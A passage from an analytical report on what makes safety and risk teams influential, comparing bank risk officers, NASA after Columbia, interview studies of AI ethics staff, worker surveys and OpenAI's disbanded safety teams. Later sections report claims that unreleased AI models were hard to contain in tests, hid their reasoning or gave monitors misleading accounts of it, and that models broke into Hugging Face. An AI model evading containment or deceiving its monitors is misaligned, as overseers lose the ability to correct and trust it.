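The other explanation is "organizational licensing". Once a bank had a risk officer, its trading-desk managers may have watched their own risks less closely because that was now someone else's job. But in the experiments with AI agents, appointing a safety lead helped on the sepsis task. However, that lead could repair the whole program, whereas a risk officer can't personally inspect and fix every trade.

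Pernell says that Canadian banks are a puzzle for this account. Many of them also appointed chief risk officers before the crisis, but they got into far less trouble with derivatives. Canadian officers may have had different priorities, or their chief executives and investors may have controlled them better.

### Tools and contacts at two British banks

Statistics on pay and job titles can't show how a risk manager gets a lender to change a decision. In *How do risk managers become influential* (2014), Hall, Mikes and Millo report on a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks. They looked at how the managers formed personal connections with decision-makers and made and adapted tools such as reports.

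In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compare the risk groups at two banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The groups had the same formal influence, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's outside its own areas of expertise.

Mikes and colleagues attribute the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers looked inside and outside the bank for important problems they could help with. They built tools, such as quarterly risk reports, that spread their way of thinking. They used business managers' ideas when designing these tools but kept control of the design, and they made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were good at only some of these things.

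CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes research on a risk manager at an unnamed British bank who rose over a decade from checking forms to advising on strategy. At a key moment, she distributed 10,000 booklets that presented her department's view of risk as one for the whole bank.

An equivalent tool at an AI company might be a one-page test report that every product manager has to read before proposing a launch date. If the safety team writes the report's questions, product managers may start to think about them months before the team has to object to anything. This fits the experiments in which people preferred critics they saw as constructive insiders.

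The two banks are the best evidence here that contact with daily work matters, because their risk groups had the same formal position. But there were only two banks, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how interested their chief executives were in risk. Mikes and colleagues also describe which experts win top management's attention, which is different from changing its decisions. The American risk managers of the 1990s won attention by becoming less cautious. Saxon's managers had some protection against this because they kept control of their tools. If product managers could rewrite a safety team's test report, it might reach everyone in the company but contain few warnings.

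### NASA before and after Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight*, a briefcase-sized piece of foam had come off during the launch and damaged the shuttle's heat protection. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged area, but managers did not obtain them. NASA's safety organisation did not take up the engineers' concern.

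NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concludes that this was not true in practice. The shuttle programme's safety staff failed to assess anomalies properly and often accepted critical risks without evidence, even when they had the tools to do better.

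The board traced part of the problem to money and organisation. The safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, even though they were supposed to check its work. The safety office at NASA's headquarters set policy but did not direct the safety staff who worked on the shuttle. Safety engineering was also separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to affect the shuttle's design. The safety staff therefore had what is probably the worst combination, dependence on the programme without closeness to its daily technical work.

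Investigators of the Challenger disaster, which killed seven astronauts in 1986, had criticised NASA's "silent safety program", and the board found that the program was silent again by 2003. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of deeper causes, which includes years of tight resources, schedule pressure and a habit of treating an experimental vehicle as routine.

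The board recommended an independent technical authority to own the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which would let the shuttle fly without meeting a requirement. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and take direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff.

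This is much more power than OpenAI's safety panel has. In NASA's terms, OpenAI's chief executive is responsible for the schedule and also grants the waivers.

NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests, and gave its chief engineer technical authority independent of the shuttle's managers. It later moved much of this authority into the engineering and safety offices of its field centres.

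An open disagreement tested the new arrangements in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. Foam was still a concern. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, recommended against launching. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely.

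The safety chief had no influence on whether the launch went ahead, but the objection was on the record, and the person who overruled it had to do so knowingly and take responsibility. Before Columbia, the head of NASA had never had to make such a choice about the engineers' concern. The shuttle's safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right. Even with a 1 in 50 risk of losing the shuttle, which would be terrible for a crewed flight, it would have come home safely 98% of the time.

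One accident also can't show which of NASA's faults mattered most. The board blamed the agency's culture as much as the foam, but in a history volume published by NASA (2006), La Porte calls organisational culture a "slippery concept". It is easier to find signs of a bad culture after a disaster than to know how many organisations with the same signs have never had a disaster.

### What went with influence

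The table separates four features that people often combine when they call a safety team "strong". "Unknown" means that the research did not measure the feature or did not separate it from others.

| Specialists | Formal authority | Rank | Own budget | Close to daily work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk managers at US banks with a high index | Unknown | High | Unknown | Unknown | Lower tail risk |
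| Risk officers appointed because of the 2010 law | Duties set by law | Varied | Unknown | Unknown | No clear reduction in risk |
| Saxon's risk managers | Same as Anglo's on paper | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Widely involved in critical work |
| Anglo's risk managers | Same as Saxon's on paper | Unknown | Unknown | Less | Little visibility |
| Shuttle safety staff before 2003 | Could stop work on paper | Weak | No | No | Rarely challenged risks |
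| NASA's safety chief in 2006 | Could object formally | High | Yes | Unknown | Objected, but the launch went ahead |

Formal authority alone has the weakest record. NASA's staff could stop work in theory but rarely did, and banks could fill a legally required post without becoming safer. High rank was associated with smaller losses in the banks Ellul and Yerramilli studied, although those banks may have been more careful to begin with. Closeness to daily work was associated with influence at Saxon. An independent budget seems sensible after the Columbia accident, but NASA changed its funding along with many other things, so the effect of funding alone is unknown.

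These features can also conflict. A team that joins in daily work may gradually adopt the views of the people it works with, as the risk managers of the 1990s perhaps did. An independent budget wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it easier for the team to keep disagreeing. A company could therefore seat its testers among the engineers but have someone outside the product organisation pay them and decide on their promotions.

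None of the bank or NASA research measured how strongly the specialists identified with their own group. The health-care studies measured identification but not influence. Saxon's risk managers may therefore have been a proud and distinctive group, or may have thought of themselves simply as bankers, since either could fit the results.

The comparison with AI companies has other limits. Bank risk managers can tell a reluctant executive that a supervisor will ask about a loan, and supervisors have long had the power to punish banks. AI regulators are newer and have less experience. Banks roughly agree on what a loss is and have decades of records. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights by 2003. Safety teams at AI companies worry partly about disasters that have never happened, so nobody can count how many they have prevented.

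The people at risk also differ. A bank's reckless trades can destroy the bank, which gives its shareholders and executives a reason to listen to its risk managers, though they don't always. Much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who have never dealt with the company. Finally, Ellul and Yerramilli needed 72 banks and 16 years of data to detect a fairly small effect. Even if every leading AI company published the rank and pay of its head of safety, researchers would have perhaps a dozen companies to compare.

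## What staff report in interviews, surveys and public statements

Staff can describe parts of a release decision that don't appear in share prices or accident reports, such as who had to ask for an invitation to the launch meeting. For several years, researchers have interviewed people who work on ethics and safety in technology companies, and in 2026 many employees of AI companies also began to speak publicly. Their accounts are first-hand, but people who talk to researchers and journalists may not be typical of their colleagues, and few of them see the whole decision.

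### Ethics teams without a product

Most of the interview studies describe "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" teams from before 2024. These teams worked mainly on problems such as toxic content and unfair treatment of some users, and rarely on the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon. But like today's safety teams, they had to persuade other departments to change a product.

Rakova and colleagues (2021) found that major obstacles to responsible AI work included weak decision-making that nobody was accountable for and a habit of dealing with problems only as they came up. Ali and colleagues (2023) found that companies' ethical principles had little connection with what happened to their products. They called ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they tried to change their organisations from within.

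In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked how effective such staff were at changing products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States, from eight companies, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. Five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers left out lawyers, policy staff and anyone who did research without dealing with product teams.

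One interviewee's team had managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to look around the company for products to work on. The product teams that agreed to cooperate often had a member who already cared about fairness and had time to spare. Ethics staff therefore spent many hours getting to know people, which was not part of the job description for engineers and researchers. Without these contacts, they could be badly isolated. Product teams sometimes kept release dates secret from them, and one interviewee could test a product properly only by writing programs to collect its outputs as an outsider would.

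The same interviewee described joining a major launch three months before its scheduled date and said the company's message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires almost nothing of a product manager, while fixing it may mean removing a feature or delaying the launch. In one dispute, an ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, so the ethics team still had some influence on the released product.

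In other cases, companies received the information but changed nothing. People working on generative AI said their companies had known before launch about some of the problems that later made the news.

Many interviewees did not want to make the final decision. They thought their job was to supply accurate analysis, and that they lacked the background to decide which trade-offs to make in a product. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide. The argument that a distinct identity strengthens influence depends on members wanting to object, and some of these staff only wanted to inform. They may have come to see their role this way because they had no authority, as Ahlawat and colleagues think happened in some cases. Or people with modest ideas of the role may have been more likely to stay. A single interview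 with each person can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers found interviewees through LinkedIn, online groups, personal contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. They didn't interview the product managers on the other side of these disputes, who might have remembered them differently. The study is good evidence of how such staff try to change products, but interviews with 26 people can't show how often they succeed.

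### Presenting a worry as something else

Staff who can't order a change have to find a reason for it that the product team already accepts. The most effective reason was the law. One interviewee said that a single lawyer saying regulation requires something overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff would point out that a fix could prevent an expensive lawsuit, or that a law likely to pass next year would require it anyway.

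They also presented ethical problems as product defects. A chatbot that invents facts or insults people will lose customers, and a social network that pays some creators unfairly may lose them. Some interviewees talked about user experience instead of morality to avoid arguments about values. Others sincerely believed that an ethical product was simply a good one.

Ethics staff temporarily had more power during elections and after scandals or other bad press, when companies asked them to act fast and let them do more or less what they thought necessary. Some of the resulting changes lasted. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, which led to a broader project on sensitive content.

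In each case the staff appeal to the authority of someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or a newspaper. A product manager can agree to the request without accepting the ethics team's values or admitting that the team was right. The criticism may also be easier to accept because it sounds like help with a goal the product manager already has.

The drawback is that some concerns are never taken up. One product manager on an ethics team said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and clearly hurt the product. Another interviewee had worked on making models' decisions understandable to users until the team moved to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the company more than its users. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance because the audience was too small to affect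 the product team's targets.

Staff also narrowed their requests in advance because they could guess which ones product teams would refuse. A team could therefore have very little influence even if it rarely lost an argument, and outsiders would not see that it had narrowed its requests.

A safety team that relied on the same methods would do best against dangers its company already had a commercial reason to fix. Customers complain about a rude chatbot, but they are much less likely to complain about a model that has learned to hide its reasoning from testers, and may even prefer it if it does their work faster. The legal argument covers more than it did in 2023, since California and the European Union now have rules on the most severe risks from advanced models. But a team that gets used to asking only for what the law requires may stop looking for dangers that lawmakers haven't thought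 of.

Bank risk managers in the 1990s similarly won attention by offering to help the bank earn more. The ethics staff in these interviews mostly seem to have kept their original concerns but changed how they described them. Ahlawat and colleagues connect this with "soft resistance", a term from research on designers who use a company's own business language to try to change it. Such people may seem weak to outsiders but radical to their colleagues.

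Some teams started with optional reviews and had to persuade product teams to take part, which one interviewee described as "banging on virtual doors". With support from leadership, the reviews later became compulsory, alongside the existing privacy and security checks. Product teams then had to think about harms beforehand, and reviewers could require essential changes before release while leaving slower ones for later. Interviewees said senior leaders read the review documents closely and sometimes spotted data that a product team seemed to have cherry-picked.

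This is the closest thing in the interviews to a present-day safety review, and it depended on who was in charge. Several interviewees were laid off before or after taking part. One said that powerful people could wipe out such a team's work overnight.

### Engineers who know but can't act

A study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) suggests that a company may not be able to avoid these negotiations by making product engineers responsible for safety. Alessia Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could easily name ethical problems in the systems they were building, such as unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to.

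The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers lacked authority and time, and their employers rewarded speed. Vlasceanu says that raising concerns hurt people's careers. Companies still produced documents to show their commitment to ethics, a practice the researchers call "compliance theatre".

If this is right, training engineers to recognise dangers won't help much, because they already do. Changing who gets promoted, or adding testing time to the schedule before anyone sets a launch date, would help more. The result fits the sepsis experiment with AI agents, in which telling every coder that they were responsible for the whole system's safety made no difference. But the announcement doesn't include the number of interviews, and an engineer who designs software for a bank has a very different job from one who trains a leading AI model. The researchers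 plan a larger survey.

### Two research communities

Findings about ethics staff may not apply to safety teams, because the two groups have different backgrounds. Safety researchers tend to worry about losing control of very capable systems, while ethics researchers tend to worry about harm AI is already doing, particularly to disadvantaged groups. Some ethics researchers think talk of human extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some engineers find the ethics researchers' demands too vague to build into a model.

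In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords and 9.5% matched both. They then linked people who had co-written papers, counting only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

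In the study, 83.1% of the co-authorship links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. A calculation from the researchers' figures suggests that the share would have been about half if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The two communities were also further apart in the wider network than expected by chance. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

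The two fields are separate, but less completely than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. About 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched both sets of keywords, and the published percentages add up only if the 83.1% either leaves these authors out or assigns each of them to one side. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But the figure was 52.9% when the field labels were assigned at random, so most of this reflects a general pattern in co-authorship, where a few prolific people connect almost everyone.

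The analysis maps research communities, not company teams. It doesn't record who worked for which company, and it misses contact between people who don't publish together. Members of a safety team who have never written a paper with an ethics researcher may still talk to product engineers every day, and that contact probably matters more for the next release than co-authorship does.

The split could still weaken both teams at a company that has a safety team and an ethics team. Suppose there is time for one more week of testing before a launch. If the safety team asks to spend it on cyberattacks and the ethics team asks to spend it on bias, an executive can treat the requests as competing and perhaps refuse both. If the teams knew each other's work, they would be more likely to make a joint request for two weeks.

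### Silence in meetings

A much-repeated figure from October 2026 is that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company.

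The 82% figure is weak evidence about safety teams. It includes anyone who had even once kept quiet about a concern, however often they had spoken up, and the concern could be about safety, capability or accuracy. An engineer who once failed to mention that a demonstration exaggerated a product's abilities counts the same as a tester who kept quiet about a dangerous result. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than safety staff, and the figure means little without knowing how the agency found its respondents. According to Mousicos, 72% of them would support a memorandum to pause AI capability, so they may have been more worried than most people in the industry.

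A different question gives a very different number. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which three in ten respondents said they didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour inside their company. The respondents use AI at work rather than build it, which may explain some of the difference. The change in question may also explain some of it, because a person can feel generally safe reporting problems and still remember one meeting where it seemed wiser to say nothing.

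The effect of silence also depends on whether someone else reports the problem. It matters a great deal when the only person who has seen a result withholds it, but if five testers know about a fault and one reports it, the silence of the other four may not matter. A survey of individuals can't distinguish these cases.

The reasons people give for staying quiet are believable. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, he risked shares worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would risk that much over a smaller disagreement, such as whether to spend two more weeks on testing.

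Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI warned that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so. But a dismissal can frighten colleagues even if the company had a good reason, because colleagues often don't learn what it was.

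A formal way of reporting concerns could help if staff trusted it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's ran through the company's legal team, which would also have had to respond on the company's behalf if a complaint led to a dispute. A tester who suspected that a release broke the law might reasonably have hesitated to tell those lawyers first.

AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, in which they ask staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they could raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate the concerns they do raise. To keep out impostors, the survey includes trivial questions that only an employee of such a company could answer. AIWI has promised a report but seems not to have published any results yet.

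The optimistic argument about identity implies that people speak up more at companies with a close-knit safety team. AIWI's survey won't show whether this is true, because respondents don't have to name their employer and AIWI says it will not compare companies. The survey also relies on volunteers, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to have heard of an organisation for whistleblowers.

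### Who speaks in public

In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on frominside.ai. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the first twelve interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.

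Nanda says he would leave his job if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Neither reason has much to do with company loyalty. Nanda seems to judge his job by its effects, as Hirschman's Vietnam-era officials did, and like them, he may find it hard to notice if his work stops making a difference.

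Palisade had recorded 22 interviews but published only twelve, and it admits that the twelve are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

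Current and former employees have different reasons to mislead, or at least to emphasise one side. Former employees can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and they may want to justify having left. Current employees know what is happening now, but their employer pays them and they may own its shares. They could also benefit from frightening people, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

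Smartmania also reports on a survey of AI researchers in general, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,489 respondents put the probability of extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18% on average. The median was 10%, the same as Nanda's minimum. If these figures are accurate, some safety staff may differ from other researchers less in their estimate of the danger than in their decision to spend their careers on it.

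But only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, which could distort the result a great deal. Suppose it had asked 1,000 people, 200 of whom were gravely worried. If 20% of the worried people and 7.5% of the others replied, 40 of the 100 replies would come from worried people, and the worried group would look twice as large as it was. If worried people were less willing to reply than others, their group would look too small.

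*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat was not their main concern. The two surveys need not conflict, because a researcher might think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century but answer "fraud" because it is almost certain to increase next year. When a safety team asks for a delay, an executive could truthfully cite whichever survey supports the decision they prefer.

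Staff had similar worries before 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report that described significant concern among workers at some leading AI companies. This makes the public statements of 2026 harder to interpret, because staff might have become more worried or more willing to say so. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI favours the second explanation. In a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, he says that for a long time people were scared of being seen as alarmist or extreme. If he is right, the gap between the staff's private views and company policy may have hardly changed, even though the public disagreement has grown enormously.

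### Acting across companies

Staff also began to act with people at competing companies. According to The Irish Times, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast. After Coxon's resignation, workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office chats and encrypted messages and at private dinners. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

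The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff wants to make this more organised. It aims to secure stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the coalition, encouraged people who stay in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Hirschman thought speaking up works better when others believe the speaker might leave. The coalition could make a threat to leave more serious if many people at several companies made it together.

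Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that these people's loyalty may have moved from their team or employer to a profession. Coxon and Irving have each worked at more than one of the leading companies, and an employee who changes jobs can keep the same friends and opinions. The workers also asked for an industry-wide slowdown, which would give none of their employers an advantage over the others. In Packer's model, people dissent to change the norms of a group they identify with, and here that group might be the whole AI industry.

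But nobody has measured how strongly these employees identify with their team, company or profession, before or after July, and they could have strong ties to all three. Six people told The New York Times that some workers were taking their case to top executives at their own companies, which looks more like dual identification than like giving up on an employer. Someone who no longer cared about Anthropic would have less reason to argue with its leaders. Researchers have also long known people at rival laboratories, so these contacts may predate the break-in, which gave them something urgent to discuss.

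An executive may argue that a pause would be useless unless competitors paused too. A single safety team can't address this argument, but staff acting across companies can. Suppose four companies will each pause only if all the others do, and staff at each have a 50% chance of persuading their executives. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. Coordinated staff could do much better, because an executive who hears that rivals are close to agreeing has less reason to refuse.

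In response, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival laboratories. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay arguing for a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon agreed.

It is harder to show that the staff caused this. Altman had warned in 2023 that AI could cause grievous harm, and Amodei had called for regulation in 2025, so both already held roughly these views. The break-in, the public reaction to Coxon and attention from Congress could also have prompted the statements. Agreeing to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to little when it doubts that everyone else will. The Irish Times mentions several reasons for doubt, including competition from China, the companies' plans to sell shares to the public and their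 fear that an agreement could break competition law.

Irving considers the executives' response inadequate. According to Smartmania, he thinks the companies overestimate how much of the problem is coordination, since each could stop on its own. If he is right, the staff may have won agreement on a principle that allows every company to wait for the others. None of the executives' statements named a model that their company would delay in response.

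### Fears about unreleased models

By late November, some of the dispute was about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Sources also said these models were hard to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

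Some employees wanted their companies to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for one news story but a tiny fraction of two companies that employ thousands of people. Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell how many belonged to safety teams or had seen the models themselves. At least some of those who described the debate about training new models worked outside the companies. A journalist writing about alarm is also likely to hear from alarmed people, since an engineer who thinks a model is fine has little reason to risk their job by telling a reporter so.

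The report doesn't give its sources' job titles, so it is unclear how far the worry extends beyond safety staff. If most of the sources were safety staff, a gap between their views and the company's would be expected, since people who worry about AI risk are more likely to choose safety work. If many of them built the models, the worry has spread beyond the safety team, and the gap is between executives and much of their technical staff. Executives would then find it harder to dismiss the worry as the view of a few people who always object.

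Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson added that the company's responsibility began in training and included how its own staff used models.

Anthropic's point seriously weakens the case of employees who want to keep dangerous models inside the company. If they succeeded, the release decision would look very cautious, and outsiders could not misuse the model. But staff could still use it to build the next one, and a model that is hard to contain can do harm without being released. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were also unreleased. A ban on public release might achieve little for employees who fear losing control of AI more than they fear criminals.

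The most concrete change in either company's reply came from Anthropic, whose spokesperson said the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. This would be a clear case of influence, at an earlier stage than a release decision, if safety staff had asked for the delay and executives would otherwise have gone ahead. But the spokesperson's explanation is equally consistent with the security department having asked for it, or with Amodei having decided on it alone.

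## OpenAI: a succession of safety teams

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI had at least four teams preparing for the dangers of advanced AI. It closed three of them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the fourth, which OpenAI denies.

| Team | Period | Main task | Last leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Finding ways to control AI smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
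| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Joshua Achiam |
| Preparedness | October 2023 to July 2026 (OpenAI disputes the end) | Testing new models for catastrophic risks | Dylan Scandinaro |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

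### Superalignment

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team hoped to build an automated researcher that could do much of this work. In one early project, members used a small, old model to train a much stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. This research had little to do with whether the next version of ChatGPT was fit to launch.

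On paper the team had both rank and resources. Sutskever was OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and he sat on the board when the team began. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, the team's share would shrink as the company bought more computers. If OpenAI's computing power grew fivefold in four years, the team would have 4% of the total.

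Leike said OpenAI had not kept even this promise. Sam Altman reaffirmed the 20% figure in August 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, but by then the team no longer existed and the pledge covered safety work in general. A company can count many things as safety work, including filters that stop a chatbot from swearing, so the new pledge was harder to check.

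*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary from Interconnects, argues that OpenAI could have spared a fifth of its computing power for safety when it was a small research company, but not once it needed huge investments and had serious competitors. If so, the team would probably have lost its computing power however well its members got on with everyone else. But the original promise covered only computers that OpenAI had already secured, so later growth should have made the promise easier to keep.

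Sutskever's rank did not protect the team either. In November 2023 he and three other directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within a week, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. The directors had far more formal authority than any safety team, but they couldn't use it against the wishes of almost everyone who worked there. (They said that Altman had not been candid with them and did not mention a particular release, so this was not a straightforward dispute about safety.)

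Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike complained publicly that safety culture had come second to "shiny products", as Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports. He had argued with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before he left, which in Hirschman's terms is voice before exit. Leike then joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over OpenAI's alignment work but left for Anthropic that August.

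### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness gave advice but had no part in approving models. When Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. If he was right, the executives already agreed with the team's main warning and carried on anyway, so the team could not have changed their course by arguing better.

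Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and assigned the other members to existing teams. Pamela Mishkin, who had led the economists, later announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff.

Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which Altman had announced a month earlier. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Mission Alignment had seven employees and promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI transferred all seven to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist".

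The main job of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, now closed, was to remind colleagues what the company was for. It apparently did not test models, so calling it a safety team, as journalists usually do, is a stretch. Psychologists would say these reminders emphasised the larger group's identity, and they may have helped safety staff who wanted to argue that a hasty launch betrayed the mission. But the team had only seven people in a company of several thousand, so it could not have reminded colleagues very often.

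All three teams ended at about the time their leaders left or changed jobs. Perhaps each team depended on one or two people's standing with Altman. The leaders may also have left because they could see their teams had no future.

### Preparedness and the changes of July 2026

Preparedness was different because its work formed part of the release procedure. In a 2023 statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that it was creating a team to research and monitor catastrophic risks, alongside its existing Safety Systems team. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that Preparedness scored each model after training and again after developers had tried to reduce the risks. The scores went to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises executives on releases. A test that a company's own rules require is harder to skip than advice about AGI, which the company can stop seeking without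 anyone noticing.

This may be why Preparedness survived several changes of leader. The first, Aleksander Madry, moved to a research post in July 2024. By April 2025 The Decoder was calling Johannes Heidecke the "Chief of Preparedness". Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, by then head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

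The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had shut down Preparedness at the end of July and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied in a statement also sent to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain.

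Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the Financial Times and OpenAI agree that different people are now responsible for different dangers. The two disagree about whether those people still make up a team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied, and OpenAI has not withdrawn its denial.

Both accounts could describe the same organisation chart. OpenAI's is right, in the sense that matters for releases, if three leaders and their staff meet every week, compare results and write one assessment of each model. The Financial Times's is right if they work in separate departments and share only a boss. The statement names the subjects and the person at the top but not how the people in between work together, so it doesn't settle which account is right.

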